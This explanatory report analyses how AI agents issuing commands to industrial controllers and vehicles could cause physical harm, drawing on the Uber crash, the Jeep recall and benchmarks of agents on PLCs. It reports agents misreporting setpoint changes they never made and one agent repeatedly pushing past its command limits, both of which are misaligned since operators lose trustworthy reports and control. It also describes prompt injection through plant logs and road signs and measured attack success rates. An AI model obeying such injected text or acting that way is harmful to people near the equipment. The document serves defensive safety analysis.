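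Removing the pause alone would have achieved fairly little, because Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² of extra deceleration per second. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. If the car had immediately braked at the full 7 m/s², it would have reached that point at about 28 km/h instead of 63. With the build-up limit, it would have reached it at about 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed hard braking to soften unavoidable impacts, and raised the build-up limit fourfold.

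The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever automated driving was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module could not prioritise between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get clear, and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a physical test with a dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

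The only remaining safeguard was the operator, whose job was to watch the road and intervene. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin braking in time. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one.

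The operator's failure to watch the road was partly predictable. She had completed the same route in automated mode 73 times, and research on supervising machines consistently finds that people watch less carefully when failures are rare. Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also cut each car's crew from two people to one.

The crash is good evidence of what happens when a company gives a new controller authority over the brakes, switches off the existing protection so the two don't conflict, and relies on a person to step in when the controller fails. No language model was involved, and nobody sent a command to hold the brakes off. But an agent with permission to delay braking would create the same hazard, and a supervisor who looked up one second before the impact would be just as late.

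Uber's remedy also suggests a safer way to add a controller. Its engineers changed the frequency of their radars, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and worked with Volvo to determine which system has priority when both request emergency braking. Priority depends on the circumstances, and there may be no simple rule that works better. For example, always obeying the request for harder braking would stop an agent from suppressing the brakes, but it would also let the agent slam on the brakes at motorway speed.

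The crash was a single collision with an experimental system in 2018, and driving software has improved greatly since then, so we can't use it to estimate how often an agent would send a dangerous braking command. Two researchers had demonstrated three years earlier that an attacker could reach the brakes of an ordinary car from outside, which the crash doesn't show.

### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could remotely control parts of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee through its internet-connected entertainment system. SecurityWeek reported that they could stop the engine and disable the brakes. The demonstration did not involve AI, but it matters here because a radio, which would not normally be rated as critical to safety, gave access to functions at the highest integrity level when the barrier between the two networks failed.

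The mobile network provider closed the remote connection on 22 July, and Fiat Chrysler submitted a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles the next day (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015)). Fiat Chrysler stated in its filing that it had not determined the flaw to be a safety defect. The regulator rejected that position in its recall letter, NHTSA's *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015). It told the company that it had to carry out the recall regardless, which meant that a security weakness could now trigger a recall just as a mechanical fault could.

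Updating the cars took much longer than closing the connection. Owners received the new software on a USB drive, downloaded it, or went to a dealer. By the company's first progress report in October 2015, 38 per cent of the cars had the update. By July 2017, nearly 99 per cent had it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). Many cars can now install updates over the air, which shortens the wait but also gives a fleet agent a way to change brake software. A company whose agent can send commands to its vehicles needs a central switch that cuts off the agent's account if those commands become dangerous, because repairing each vehicle is too slow.

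No criminal use of the flaw came to light. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the investigation, lists 30 complaints or reports that owners linked to hacking, 26 of them made after a magazine published the demonstration. Most concerned features such as the radio or air conditioning, and none involved the steering and braking effects that the researchers had produced. Investigators confirmed no case of hacking. This is reassuring about those 1.4 million cars but is weak evidence about agents, because an attacker in 2015 needed rare skill and a reason to hurt a stranger. Without that skill or motive, an agent with a legitimate account on a fleet tool could still hurt someone by mistake.

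UN Regulation No. 155 set binding international rules on vehicle cybersecurity. It became mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all newly produced vehicles in July 2024 in the countries that apply it, including the EU members, the UK and Japan, according to Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant*. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to assess the risks of the whole vehicle, including its interactions with external systems, test its protections before approval, and keep monitoring for attacks once the vehicle is on the road. If part of the vehicle is set aside for running aftermarket software and services, authorities must refuse approval unless the manufacturer has properly secured that part.

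An agent that sends commands from a fleet server is an external system in this sense, so a manufacturer that offers such a connection should have to include it in the assessment. The regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, but it mainly addresses cyberattacks. It is less clear how far an assessment would have to cover an authorized agent that sends the wrong command. The United States does not apply the regulation, but NHTSA can still oversee a recall there once someone has found a defect, as it did in 2015.

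## Why would an agent working for its owner issue a dangerous command?

An agent can send a dangerous command by mistake, or because it follows instructions that an outsider placed in something it reads. Either way, the command comes from an authorized account, and the controller treats it like any other. Mistakes are easier to study because researchers can give an agent a simulated plant, introduce a fault and watch how the agent responds.

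### Misreading the fault

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a chemical plant in which a reactor feeds a distillation column, with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. They ran 20 test cases, each with a fault or combination of faults, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that reads low. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, ranked first a fault that was actually present in 15 of the 20 cases. The larger GPT-5 mini did so in 18, and a simple rule-based program in 14.

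Most of the errors involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted gas vent and a faulty pressure sensor. Confusing those two on our air vessel could be dangerous, because if the pressure really is rising and the agent blames the sensor, it will leave the inlet valve open. Galitsky and Rybalov (2026) call diagnoses like this, which sound plausible but conflict with the sensor data or the physics of the plant, "process-control hallucinations".

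An agent can also fail to notice that anything is wrong. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) gave five models 60 sets of sensor readings. The models were nearly perfect when one sensor had crossed its limit. None gave an early warning when several readings were high at once but each was still below its limit, as when a vessel is at 7.8 bar and unusually hot. The five included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are old, and newer models may do better.

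Agents make some wrong diagnoses because they don't know the particular plant. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested agents on records from a real PLC-controlled air-drying plant in South Korea. Each of the nine tasks had a tempting wrong answer. In one, the unit's own automatic control had twice stopped a drying rotor outside its schedule, which looked like a fault. Agents that saw only the tags (the names of the measurements and setpoints) and their units of measurement avoided the tempting answer in about 60 per cent of trials. When the prompt included a written description of the plant, they avoided it in about 80 per cent.

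### The right diagnosis and the wrong action

An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still issue an unsafe command. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) call this a hidden action failure in *ADMITBench*, because a test that marks only the diagnosis would miss it. In their example, an agent recognises that a heat-producing reactor has lost cooling, but then recommends a step that relies on a suspect flow measurement, breaks a procedure, or comes after the reactor has crossed a safety limit.

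One bad action in the simulated plant was to lower the target level of a leaking drum that collects liquid from the top of the column. The controller then drew out more liquid, on top of what was leaking. The low-level trip came about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 if the agent had done nothing. The command may have looked like a repair because it shrank the gap between the target and the falling level. The safety function worked, so the result in a real plant would probably have been lost production. But an operator would have had nearly two thirds less time to find the leak.

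More information did not reliably help. Vyas and Mercangöz gave the models an operating manual and extra detail about the control loops in six scenarios where the plant had stopped. In several trials, both GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini still proposed pumping more liquid out of a drum that was already draining. This differs from the result from South Korea, where a written description clearly helped. One possible explanation is that a description can explain what a reading means, but the model must still work out how a change in one unit will affect the next before choosing an action.

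In another case, a gas vent slowly lost capacity, and the agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target. The plant kept running during the fault but stopped after the simulation had removed it, because the agent's corrections had upset the balance between the reactor and the column and the drum ran low.

Removing the agent would avoid its mistakes but lead to more plant stops. With no agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, compared with 9 when GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions and software checked only that its commands were valid requests. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so the exact numbers could shift, but the difference is large.

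### False and stale readings

A sensible decision can be dangerous if it relies on a false reading. Suppose the pressure sensor on our air vessel reads 2 bar too low. The screen shows the usual 6 bar, but the real pressure is 8, and an alarm that uses the same sensor stays silent. If an agent then raised the target to 7.5 bar, which looks safely below the alarm limit, the real pressure would climb toward 9.5. Only the SIS, which has its own sensor, would stop the rise at 9.

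A false humidity reading, held at 0 per cent, set off a chain of stops that led to a shutdown at the South Korean plant. No agent was involved. Joo and Kim later asked agents to explain the incident from the records. The agents earned full marks for naming the trigger when their prompt included the lesson the operators had written down. They earned a third of the marks when they had to search the operating journal for it, which they seldom did.

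Agents can also produce the false information themselves. Joo and Kim let two models change one setpoint per run on the live plant, with software checking each command. In at least 4 of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one run, GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and claimed to have read back the values for four of them. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant. An operator who relied on those reports could believe that a pressure had come down when it had not. Depending on the run, 24 to 68 per cent of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the data it had just seen, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, which took readings from the plant at every turn.

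A correct reading can also go out of date while the model is working. In the simulated plant, GPT-5 nano took an average of 21 seconds per decision when it made repeated decisions without a further check. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulation during that time, but the pressure in a real vessel would keep changing. If it were rising at 0.2 bar a minute, it would rise by only 0.07 bar in 21 seconds, which hardly matters. At 2 bar a minute, it would rise by 0.7 bar. Mistral 7B, a small model on local hardware, averaged 76 seconds, so at that rate it would be acting on a reading that was 2.5 bar too low.

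### Wrong names and units

Language models sometimes invent details that look real. In the South Korean tests, agents looked up plant entries that did not exist, and GLM-5.2 made up a meaning for a status code. A command with an invented tag is usually harmless, because the control system finds nothing with that name and returns an error. A command with a real tag that belongs to the wrong machine is more dangerous, because the PLC will accept it.

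Confusing units carries a similar risk. Six bar is about 87 psi, so an agent that takes 87 from an American manual and enters it in a field measured in bar requests more than 14 times the intended pressure. Any sensible range limit would reject that, but it would probably accept the smaller error of confusing pressure above the surrounding atmosphere with pressure above a vacuum. The two differ by about 1 bar, so the agent could set our vessel to 7 bar instead of its normal 6. That would be safe in our vessel, but not in one with a safety margin of only half a bar.

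### Pushing past a limit

An agent may understand its task and still pursue it too far. Suppose the owner tells it to keep the pressure at 6 bar at a machine that the air vessel supplies. The pressure there is low because the pipe from the vessel leaks. The agent raises the vessel's target pressure to 7 bar, then 8, then 9, and each step is small and follows from the goal.

Something similar happened on the live plant in South Korea, where Joo and Kim asked GLM-5.2 to warm a test chamber by 0.6 °C. The checking software let the agent change only the temperature of the air supply, by at most 3 °C in total. In one run, the agent reached that limit and kept sending commands to exceed it. The run ended when the software had rejected five commands in a row.

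The chamber's slow response may have contributed. It has a time constant of about three hours, meaning it takes that long to make 63 per cent of its eventual change. The test program prompted the agent to continue every ten minutes, and after ten minutes the chamber has made only about 5 per cent of the change. An agent that doesn't allow for the delay will conclude that its last command did too little and send another.

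The software refused 25 of 61 commands across all 14 runs. Most of these refusals are not alarming, because Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setpoint they could change or what the limits were, and the agents had to learn both from refusals. Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water temperature, which, according to the plant's documents, should be adjusted together with the air supply. The agents brought the chamber into its target range in 12 runs. The run with five refusals in a row is more worrying, because by then the agent had received the information it needed to stop.

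### How often agents propose something unsafe

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026, Autonomous Intelligent Systems) gives one of the few overall rates of unsafe proposals by language models. The study covered five simulated scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a model chemical plant that researchers have used as a shared test since 1993, and the other two were a reactor and a dryer. In 50 runs, the models proposed unsafe actions between 10 and 70 per cent of the time.

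The range is wide partly because the scenarios differ so much. Schall chose the reactor and the dryer to mark the best and worst cases, which ranged from no hallucinations to safety violations in 70 per cent of runs. The sample is also small. If the 50 runs were spread evenly over the five scenarios, each scenario had ten, so a rate of 10 per cent represents a single run.

Schall's checks cover two types of invalid proposal. One is a structural error, such as naming a tag that is not on the plant's engineering diagram or trying to operate a device that cannot be operated. The other is an action on the scenario's list of forbidden actions. Fixed rules caught every proposal of these two types, but they did not measure how much damage each would have done.

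The rates therefore can't replace the earlier calculation's assumption of one dangerous pressure command a year. That assumption meant about 1 dangerous change in 3,650. Even Schall's lowest rate is 365 times higher, but it counts forbidden actions, few of which would burst a vessel. Still, the figures make it hard to defend letting a model send commands to a plant with no check in between.

### An accident with a real controller

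Most of the mistakes so far happened in simulations or behind software that refused the bad commands. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, September 2026) describes an accident with real hardware during laboratory work by the security company Forescout. Its researchers were using Anthropic's Claude to develop attack software for a PLC. One of the programs Claude generated and tested on the PLC overwrote part of its permanent memory, leaving the device unusable.

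The researchers had intended to take control of the PLC, not to destroy it. A backup of the PLC's program is no use if the PLC can no longer run it. In a working plant, the effect would depend on what the valves do when their controller fails. Engineers often choose valves that spring shut when the signal is lost, which is good for the feed to our air vessel but bad for a cooling water line.

Forescout concluded that "an authorized agent taking the wrong action" is a more immediate danger than an agent that decides by itself to attack. One ruined PLC is weak evidence for such a general claim, and this agent was helping with an attack at the time. However, the results from the simulated plants also support the claim, since the agents there did harm while trying to fix a fault.

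### Instructions hidden in plant documents

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. It works because a language model receives the owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Training teaches the model to tell the two apart, but not perfectly.

Suppose the agent on our air vessel reads the maintenance log every morning. A contractor may be allowed to write in the log but not to touch the controls. If the contractor adds an instruction to raise the pressure and the agent obeys, the contractor has changed the pressure through the agent's account. Repair tickets can be even more exposed, because some companies let customers or suppliers submit them. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes this kind of attack, called prompt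 injection, as a credible threat once a model reads text from the plant.

A false statement in the log may work as well as an instruction. The contractor could write that an inspector has approved the vessel for 14 bar, and the agent might then choose the higher target by itself. False statements are harder to prevent than instructions because the agent is supposed to learn facts from the log.

Hijacking also makes a wrong command more likely to be dangerous. Random slips are mostly harmless because few wrong numbers are dangerous. An attacker picks a dangerous number on purpose, can send it when the control room is busy, and can tell the agent to raise the alarm limit first.

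### Misleading signs

The published measurements come mostly from vehicles and drones, where the hidden instruction is a sign in view of the camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs on two models that interpret images, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. The table shows how often each model made the decision the attacker wanted, without a sign and with one.

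| Test | Decision the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing | Land on the crowded roof | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Driving model shown street images | A wrong action, such as driving on while people cross | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Drone searching for a police car | Follow a different car | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
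| Small robot vehicle, sign on the obstacle ahead | Drive into the obstacle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Small robot vehicle, sign beside its route | Drive into the obstacle | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

The robot tests used printed signs and a real camera, with varying light and positions. In one test, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Better visual perception would not have prevented this error. It might have made it more likely, because Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's higher success rates against GPT-4o on new images to the model's superior reading of text.

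These rates are for a well-prepared attacker, because Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's standing instructions and could test signs on it beforehand, and they searched for the most effective signs. In the landing test, signs with well-chosen words but an untuned appearance fooled GPT-4o in about 25 per cent of images, compared with 73 per cent for fully tuned signs on the same set. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and most self-driving cars don't rely on a general-purpose model to decide when to brake. The results are a reason for caution about using one that way, but they don't measure how often a sign would fool a car on the road today.

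Attackers can also mislead a model with patterns that contain no readable words. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests on two small robot vehicles that took their driving decisions from vision language models. The vehicles completed their task in 72 per cent of attempts without printed patterns around them and 11 per cent with them. An incomplete task is not necessarily a crash, but a vehicle that can't follow its route is probably unsafe.

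A driving model has to obey road signs, which are instructions from strangers, so telling it to ignore all text would be a poor defence. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) uses two edited street scenes to show the difficulty of knowing which text to obey. In one, the model followed a billboard advertisement's instruction to turn right, although the user had told it to drive ahead. In the other, the model drove on despite a road closure sign.

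## Can an agent that is told to cause physical damage do it?

An attacker who hijacks a plant's agent, or runs their own, still needs it to produce a physical effect. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this on real controllers. Five models tried to push a simulated process into a harmful condition and hold it there for 30 seconds. They succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31.3 per cent).

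### How the test worked

The researchers connected four commercial PLCs, each from a different maker, to a computer that simulated the equipment. Each PLC received simulated sensor readings, ran its control program and sent out commands, and the computer calculated how the levels and temperatures would respond. This setup, called hardware in the loop, lets researchers simulate overfilling a tank without needing a real one.

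Every model attempted every combination of PLC and process three times. The agent started with a network connection to the PLC, a description of the process, the harmful goal, and limited feedback on what the process was doing. It had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which stored values mattered. It had up to an hour and 100 actions.

Before the test, Zhou and colleagues ran each combination for an hour without an agent to confirm that the process did not enter the harmful condition on its own. They also used their own script to confirm that the condition could be reached. They scored the runs from recorded network traffic and process data and ignored the agents' accounts. This was sensible because agents on the live South Korean plant often reported changes they had not made.

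| Simulated process (60 runs each) | Harmful condition | Runs that changed a relevant value | Runs that held the condition for 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | Level above 85% | 34 | 25 |
| Heater | Temperature above 130 °C | 36 | 20 |
| Heated mixing tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60 °C | 34 | 19 |
| Four connected tanks | One tank above 85%, another between 45% and 60% | 33 | 11 |

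### Where the agents failed

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Obtained a valid reading | 142 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

The most common failure was an early one, in which the agent never obtained a valid reading. This happened in 98 runs, 96 of them on two of the four PLCs. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got a reading from either of those two. The obstacle was unfamiliar communication software, not access control, so Zhou and colleagues say it will weaken over time. In a separate test, they replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that had one common interface. The agent then changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and caused the harmful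 condition in 30 of them.

Agents that could read a controller could nearly always change it too. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes, so this result applies less to a well-protected plant.

In another 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant value but couldn't sustain the harm. In 22 of them, the process never stayed in the warning condition for 5 seconds. In the other 40 it did, but the agent couldn't hold the full harmful condition for 30 seconds.

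GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. The overall success rate of 31.3 per cent matches Gemini 3.5 Flash's but would be a poor forecast for the other four models, because it averages GPT 5.5's 79 per cent with a combined 19 per cent for the rest. The results are also not a fair comparison of the companies, because Sonnet and Flash are the cheaper lines of Anthropic and Google. A low score may not mean low ability, because the scoring counts a refusal as a failure.

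GPT 5.5 succeeded in at least one of three attempts on all 16 combinations of PLC and process, but in all three attempts on only 9. The first result matters more if an attacker can try again. GPT 5.5's successful runs typically needed 38 actions.

### Why an accepted command is not yet physical harm

When a PLC accepts a write, it stores a new value, but the process may not use that value, or the control program may overwrite it in its next cycle, a fraction of a second later.

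Even when a value affects the process, the controller's feedback counteracts the change. If an agent opened the inlet valve of our air vessel slightly further but left the target at 6 bar, the PLC would close the valve again as the pressure rose. To cause damage, the agent has to make a change that the controller won't correct, and then keep the process in the harmful range despite any protective rules that push it back out.

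Connected equipment makes the agent's task harder. In the four-tank process, adding water to one tank also affects others, and the agent had to keep one tank nearly full and another about half full at the same time. Among runs that changed a relevant value, only a third succeeded in the four-tank process, compared with nearly three quarters in the single tank.

The single tank was easier partly because its protection started late. The harmful range began at 85 per cent, but the controller's high-level protection acted only at 90. The air vessel has a similar gap between its alarm at 8 bar and its trip at 9. That gap is harmless because the vessel can safely hold 9 bar, but engineers can't assume that every process is safe up to its trip point.

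The heated mixing tank had a different weakness. The hazard was a high level combined with a high temperature, but when the level rose too high, the protective logic changed the flows in and out and left the heater as it was. Zhou and colleagues recommend guarding against hazardous combinations of readings, not only extreme values of single readings. Where the consequences justify it, they also recommend safety mechanisms that do not depend on values an agent can change through the same controller.

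Giving the agents more detailed process data raised their successes from 38 to 57 in 90 matched runs on two of the PLCs. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44 to 64 per cent. Detailed data also helps operators run a plant safely, so hiding it would be a bad remedy. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that access to the data should not automatically bring permission to change anything.

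An outside attacker's agent has to work out how to communicate with the controller, and 98 runs ended at that stage. If someone hijacks an agent that the plant installed with write access, that agent already has working tools, named measurements and probably the operating manual. Once GPT 5.5 had changed a relevant value, it went on to cause the harmful condition in 38 of 40 runs. For a capable hijacked agent, that rate is probably a better guide than the overall 31.3 per cent, at least on processes as simple as these and without independent protection.

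### How far the results apply to a real plant

Zhou and colleagues gave the agents network access to the controller. In a plant that properly separates its control network from its business network, an outsider would first have to get through the business network and any defenses between it and the controllers. The benchmark does not measure how often an agent could do that.

The processes were also simplified mathematical models in which nothing could burst or burn, and no operator was watching. The protective rules ran in the same controllers that the agents were manipulating, so we can infer little from the results about how agents would fare against the separate trip and relief valve on our air vessel. A tank that stays 86 per cent full for half a minute does not in itself injure anyone, and at 0.2 bar a minute the air vessel would gain only 0.1 bar in that time. The success rate measures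 control over a process, and it would be a mistake to use it as the probability of an accident.

Other limits probably make the agents look weaker than they are. In 48 runs on one of the two difficult PLCs, the agent found the communication service but never got a reading. It used all 100 actions in 40 of those runs, and some might have succeeded with more actions. The tested models are also no longer the newest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced a successor to GPT 5.5 on 9 July, the month before PLCBench appeared, and newer models have followed. OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as having "High capability" in cybersecurity under its own safety framework.

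### Attacks that start further away

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to study longer attacks. One range, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

No model had completed the industrial range until May 2026. That month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The same version also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in PLCBench, did not solve the industrial range, according to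 The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Cooling Tower and PLCBench test different parts of an attack, so GPT 5.5 could do badly on one and well on the other. AISI's ranges, including Cooling Tower, require an agent to plan and carry out a chain of steps through a network. PLCBench tests whether an agent with access to a real controller can control the physical process behind it. Nobody has published a test that combines the two, in which an agent starts from an office computer and has to cause a sustained physical effect on real hardware while defenders try to stop it.

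AISI also gives the model initial access to the network, and the networks are small and undefended. It is now adding active defences to its ranges. However, the models were limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text they process), and AISI found that their performance would probably keep improving with more.

The Mythos result also shows how quickly such findings go out of date. An earlier version of Mythos had failed on Cooling Tower, so a plant can't judge the threat by a model's name alone. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

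Many attackers will not have access to the most capable models, whose makers can monitor their use and block accounts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, have no such controls. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight model at cyberattacks, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models. If the same lag held for Cooling Tower, an open-weight model could complete it by about the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, because AISI did not publish an industrial result for open-weight models.

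### AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

Attackers outside the laboratory have begun to use AI against PLCs, but the public evidence falls well short of showing that an agent has caused damage by itself. On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States. The targets included manufacturing, energy, water, chemical and food plants as well as commercial buildings, according to the summary from NSA (2026).

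The attackers were still doing reconnaissance and capability development, that is, finding controllers and preparing tools to use against them. NSA lists safety incidents and equipment damage as possible consequences but does not report that either had happened. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

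An agent acting alone poses a different threat from a person who asks a model for a script and then runs it. If the script fails, someone has to work out why and ask for a better one. The agents in PLCBench did this themselves, reading the controller's response after each attempt before choosing the next one. The agencies describe the scripts as AI-generated but do not describe an agent that selected targets or directed an attack.

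AI-written scripts can still make attacks more common. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to experts, AI has reduced the time and expertise attackers need but has not fundamentally changed how they break in. One of the experts, Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks, said that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before attacking it.

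### The attacks on US water systems

Attackers caused confirmed physical effects that same summer, with no confirmed help from AI. From 27 July 2026, water companies in at least seven states reported attacks on their programmable logic controllers (PLCs), according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers reached PLCs directly exposed to the internet and left the companies unable to monitor or control some of their equipment. Some systems lost pressure, and there was flooding.

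When a water network loses pressure, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. A CISA alert (2026) reports that the attacks led to boil-water notices and forced some companies to run their systems by hand for a sustained period. Officials found no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

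The known size of the campaign grew over the following month. State officials counted more than 30 affected systems in Minnesota alone (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). By August, at least a dozen states had reported attacks (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*), and CISA knew of over 100 systems that attackers had targeted in July (Kovacs, *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks*, 2026). These are counts of targets, many of which may have suffered no physical effect. Investigators suspect groups linked to Iran (Jones, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, 2026).

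The FBI and EPA say the damage to operations also depended partly on whether a PLC controlled machinery or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Losing a controller does much less harm to a company whose staff can still run the pumps by hand.

This campaign makes the 62 unsuccessful PLCBench runs somewhat less reassuring. Those agents failed because they couldn't hold a process in a precisely defined condition against its controller. The water attackers disrupted the supply with less control than that, by leaving operators unable to see or command their own equipment. An agent that can't keep four tanks at chosen levels might still be able to do the same.

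The official notices do not establish a link between the water attacks and the AI-generated scripts, although Sabin suggests one. The attacks and the scripts both involved PLCs and came within a month of each other, but the controllers in the FBI and EPA notice were made by Rockwell Automation, while the AI advisory concerns Siemens. Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor CISA's alert mentions AI. The attackers may still have used it, since a warning about exposed controllers would probably not explain how somebody wrote the attack tools.

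Sabin also describes a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown of a British power plant at about the same time. The type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown, and the newspaper reported no effect on the wider electricity supply. Mueller has "medium confidence" that the same attackers caused both the British and American incidents. The account does not attribute the shutdown to an AI agent.

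### Has an agent's command injured anyone?

Nobody has publicly attributed an injury to a command from an AI agent, whether the agent was working for its owner or for an attacker. The official notices about the water campaign mention no injuries. The closest case with real hardware is the Forescout accident, in which a program that Claude had written and tested ruined a PLC in a laboratory. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe was not driven by a language model agent.

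The lack of known accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Few plants have formally given agents write access, so there have been few opportunities for an accident. Investigators could also miss an agent's role in an accident. If an agent works through an engineer's logged-in session, the controller's log may show only the engineer's account, and a harmful setpoint would look like human error. An attacker's agent would be even harder to identify, because the victim sees only the commands, not the software that chose them. Plants could cheaply remove part of this uncertainty by giving each agent its own account and logging every command it sends.

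## How is a command scored for risk?

To stop an AI agent's dangerous commands, software has to assess each command before it reaches the controller. The software assigns the command a risk score, which is a number or class. Depending on the score, it runs the command, blocks it, or escalates it, which means holding it for an authorized person to decide.

### What goes into a score

The table lists the seven most common inputs to a risk score. Its right-hand column applies them to an agent's request to raise the air vessel's target pressure from 6 bar to 7.5 bar.

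| Input | Question | Air vessel, 6 to 7.5 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad could the result be? | A burst vessel could kill people |
| Likelihood | How probable is that result? | Low if the pressure sensor is right and the protections work |
| Reversibility | Can someone restore the earlier situation? | The target yes, at once; the pressure only as air leaves |
| Distance from a limit | How much margin remains? | 0.5 bar below the alarm |
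| Authority | May this agent make this change? | Yes, if its account covers the pressure target |
| Quality of evidence | Are the readings current, and do they agree? | Good if a second sensor also reads 6 bar |
| Time available | How soon could harm follow? | The pressure takes 7.5 minutes to reach the new target |

According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, the risk of an agent's actions depends on factors such as the range of actions it can take, their reversibility and its level of autonomy. These factors apply equally to office software and industrial plants. How close a process is to its limits matters mainly for physical equipment, and scoring schemes built for software agents tend to leave it out. *ClawSentry* (2026), for example, describes a security monitor with six inputs, including the danger of the tool,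 the sensitivity of its target and signs of prompt injection, but none measures closeness to a limit.

But one of *ClawSentry*'s inputs, the risk that has built up over a session, would be useful in a plant because it could catch an agent that raises the pressure in small steps.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, treat reversibility separately from severity. They sort software tools into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4, the strictest, which also covers any tool the classifier doesn't recognise. An action counts as exactly reversible (R1) only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has permission to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A change to a pressure target easily meets the first two conditions, because the log contains the old value, but a change that can be reversed can still kill someone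 before it is.

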